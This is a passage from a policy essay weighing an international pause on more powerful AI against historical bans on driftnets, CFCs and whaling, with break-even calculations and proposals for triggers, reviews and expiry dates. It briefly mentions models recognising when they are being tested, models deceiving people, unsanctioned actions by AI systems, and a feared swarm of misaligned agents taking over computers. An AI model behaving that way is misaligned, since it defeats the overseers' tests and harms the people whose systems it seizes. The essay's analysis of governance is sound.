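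The evidence on AI risk therefore resembles the evidence on driftnets more than that on ozone. Observers of driftnet fishing could count dead dolphins but could not tell whether the population was collapsing. Similarly, AI researchers can count incidents of misbehaviour but have no tested model that predicts how much worse the incidents will become as AI grows more capable. The doubts about Anthropic's methods are similar to Mangel's objection that the dolphin surveys were too weak to detect a serious decline.

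Anthropic lists related limitations in its own report. Models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The ozone forecasts failed in a comparable way because they left out the reactions on cloud particles that did the worst damage. Incomplete forecasts can also overstate a danger, so this is a reason to distrust confident estimates of either high or low risk.

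### Substitutes and forgone benefits

People kept their refrigerators when governments phased out CFCs. A limit on more powerful AI would similarly leave today's models in use, though people would lose whatever better models could have added. Bengio hopes to provide another substitute, an AI with no agenda that only makes honest predictions about how the world works. He told Fortune (2026) that it could speed up scientific discovery and help oversee more powerful agents. His non-profit, LawZero, has CAN$300 million from the Canadian and German governments to develop safer systems.

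This approach may work for some research, but LawZero would have to keep up with much richer companies. Many customers also want agents that do the work for them, and a system that only makes predictions would not replace them. A government seeking a military advantage would not accept a safe but weaker system. CFCs were easier to give up because they gave no country power over others.

A long ban on AI could forgo far larger benefits than any of the four regimes did. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If he is even partly right, many people would die during a long ban from diseases that AI could have cured.

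The Golden Rice estimates treated an unfinished crop as ready to plant, which is a reason to examine such claims closely. A medicine designed with AI has to go through clinical trials and reach patients, so pausing the development of better models for a year might delay cures by less than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slow. If hospitals and laboratories take decades to make full use of new tools, a short pause in building more powerful ones would also do less harm than enthusiasts expect.

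### What a pause would do to research

A pause has option value only if people learn something from it. In 2023, many researchers signed an open letter asking for a pause. Amodei thinks they would have learned little from one then, because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant extent. He argues that models are now a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two for research could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to a solution and thinks they need many years.

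The driftnet ban ended the observer programme along with the fishing. A limit on more capable AI would do less damage to research, because scientists could keep studying existing models, but they could not study the stronger models that worry them most. If METR is right that today's risk is low mainly because today's models are limited, tests on those models cannot fully settle whether stronger ones would be safe. A pause on all AI research and development, including safety experiments, would make it even harder to find out.

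The superintelligence statement does not resolve this difficulty. Scientists may never agree that a system is controllable if nobody is allowed to build anything close to it. The signatories do not name a body to judge whether there is a consensus, or a date for reviewing the ban. Their second condition, public support, may not depend on evidence. GM crops remained unpopular in much of Europe long after researchers had good evidence that the food was safe.

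### Irreversible mistakes and secret projects

Human extinction would be irreversible. People can recover from most smaller disasters, but some decisions that lead to them are also permanent. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can copy them and the company cannot take them back. The Paris signatories acknowledged that people can also remove the safeguards from such models.

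A mistaken restriction can also do permanent harm, most obviously to patients who die waiting for a cure. Amodei also fears that an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first, and democratic governments might be unable to reverse that by changing policy later. Both sides can therefore appeal to irreversible losses, and a government can't use option value to decide which losses to fear more.

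Compliance with an AI treaty would also be harder to check than it was with CFCs. Scientists discovered illegal production of CFC-11 by sampling the air, but training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the atmosphere. The largest projects need huge data centres with specialised chips, which are difficult to hide, but inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing. A limit based on computing power would become less effective as developers learned to train equally capable models with less of it.

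Some AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their systems. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the dangers from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Amodei has promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, citing supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Anthropic has started working with some. All of this access depends on the companies' consent. The Soviet Union secretly kept dumping waste after it joined the London Convention, so governments could not safely rely on each other's word about AI.

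### Break-even probabilities for a ten-year ban

The break-even formula, p > C/(eH), can show where supporters and opponents of a ban differ. Suppose governments are considering a ten-year international ban on AI more powerful than today's. The two sets of assumptions below are illustrations, not published estimates, and count only deaths among people now alive.

| Assumption | Case for the ban | Case against the ban |
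|---|---|---|
| Deaths if the danger is real (H) | 8 billion | 10 million |
| Share of those deaths the ban prevents (e) | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Deaths from delayed benefits over ten years (C) | 10 million | 50 million |
| Break-even probability | 0.25 percent | 5,000 percent |

In the first column, the feared outcome is extinction, and the ban would be worthwhile if the danger had more than one chance in 400 of being real. In the second column, the worst plausible outcome is a disaster on the scale of a very severe pandemic, and the ban prevents little of it because some countries ignore the rules. The required probability exceeds 100 percent, so this ban would do more harm than good even if the disaster were certain. The delayed benefits in the two columns amount to about 2 and 8 percent of all deaths expected worldwide over the decade.

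The size of the harm accounts for most of the difference. If supporters of the ban accepted their opponents' figure for either the delayed benefits or effectiveness, their threshold would rise only to 1.25 percent. If they accepted the opponents' figure for the harm, it would rise to 200 percent. Opponents who came to see extinction as the likely result if the danger is real, but changed nothing else, would have a threshold of 6.25 percent.

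The argument would then be about whether extinction is likely enough to dominate the calculation. Some opponents would say that extinction is conceivable but extremely unlikely, which leads to the same decision as assuming a smaller harm.

The ban itself might also cause a catastrophe, for instance by leading to a war over enforcement or by leaving the most powerful AI to a reckless government. If this adds a probability r of an equally large loss, the condition becomes:

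p > C/(eH) + r/e

Under the first column's assumptions, setting r to 1 percent raises the threshold from 0.25 to 2.25 percent. A small chance that the ban would backfire matters much more here than the delayed cures, so the ban's supporters should examine that chance as carefully as the danger from AI.

Shorter or less burdensome measures are easier to justify. If the delayed benefits are spread evenly over the decade, a one-year slowdown gives up a tenth as much as the full ban, so it needs to prevent only 5 percent of the harm to have the same 0.25 percent threshold. Audits, incident reports and shutdown tests might slightly delay useful products, with a loss equivalent to 10,000 lives. If they prevented a tenth of the harm, they would be worthwhile even on the opponents' assumptions, provided the chance of disaster exceeded 1 percent.

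We cannot get the probability of an AI disaster from the historical record. The estimate that governments have been right between 15 and 85 percent of the time comes from much smaller dangers, and nobody could have compiled a record that included human extinction. Mazur judged 58 percent of the technology warnings he studied valid, while every past prediction of imminent human extinction was wrong, but neither figure helps much in estimating the risk from AI. Amodei rightly rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, but a government still has to estimate the risk under each policy it is considering.

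### Triggers, reviews and expiry dates

The record is more useful for deciding how to design a restriction. Governments can reduce the evidence dilemma by agreeing on a trigger, a measurement that brings a stricter rule into force. Whaling countries spent decades arguing that the data were too uncertain to justify smaller catches. Governments might avoid some of that delay if they decided beforehand what evidence would be enough, such as a certain rate of unsanctioned actions by an AI system in a standard test.

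Anthropic's experience shows why someone other than the developer should define and measure the trigger. The company has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that critics object that the company dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about the risk, while Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science is changing, but a company under commercial pressure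 should not decide alone how to use it.

Reviews would have to be much more frequent than the ozone treaty's four-year cycle. In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Whether or not this happens, a panel that reported in 2030 would be describing models that developers had long since replaced. In a June progress report, METR (2026) favours periodic assessments of a whole company over assessing a single model when it goes on sale, and these would also cover models that the company uses only internally. The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could give governments a common account of the wider evidence, as the joint review of 1985 did for ozone.

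The panel's findings will matter more if governments can change the rules without negotiating a new treaty. The parties to the ozone treaty could tighten limits by a vote that bound all of them. An AI agreement should also let governments relax limits by the same majority needed to tighten them, because the whaling moratorium shows how long a restriction can last when removing it takes three-quarters of the votes.

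An expiry date would make supporters of a restriction justify it again, but the Arctic fishing agreement is a risky model because any one party can block an extension. If the feared harm is irreversible, a single government should not be able to end the protection. A one- or two-year restriction that a majority could renew would be safer. Governments could allow supervised experiments while it is in force and state at the start which results would justify renewing it.

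Lifland's plan includes a different condition for ending the pause. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. That would keep the United States from pausing alone, but it depends on what China does. If negotiations succeeded, governments would still need a rule for ending the slowdown once they had good evidence that more powerful AI was safe.
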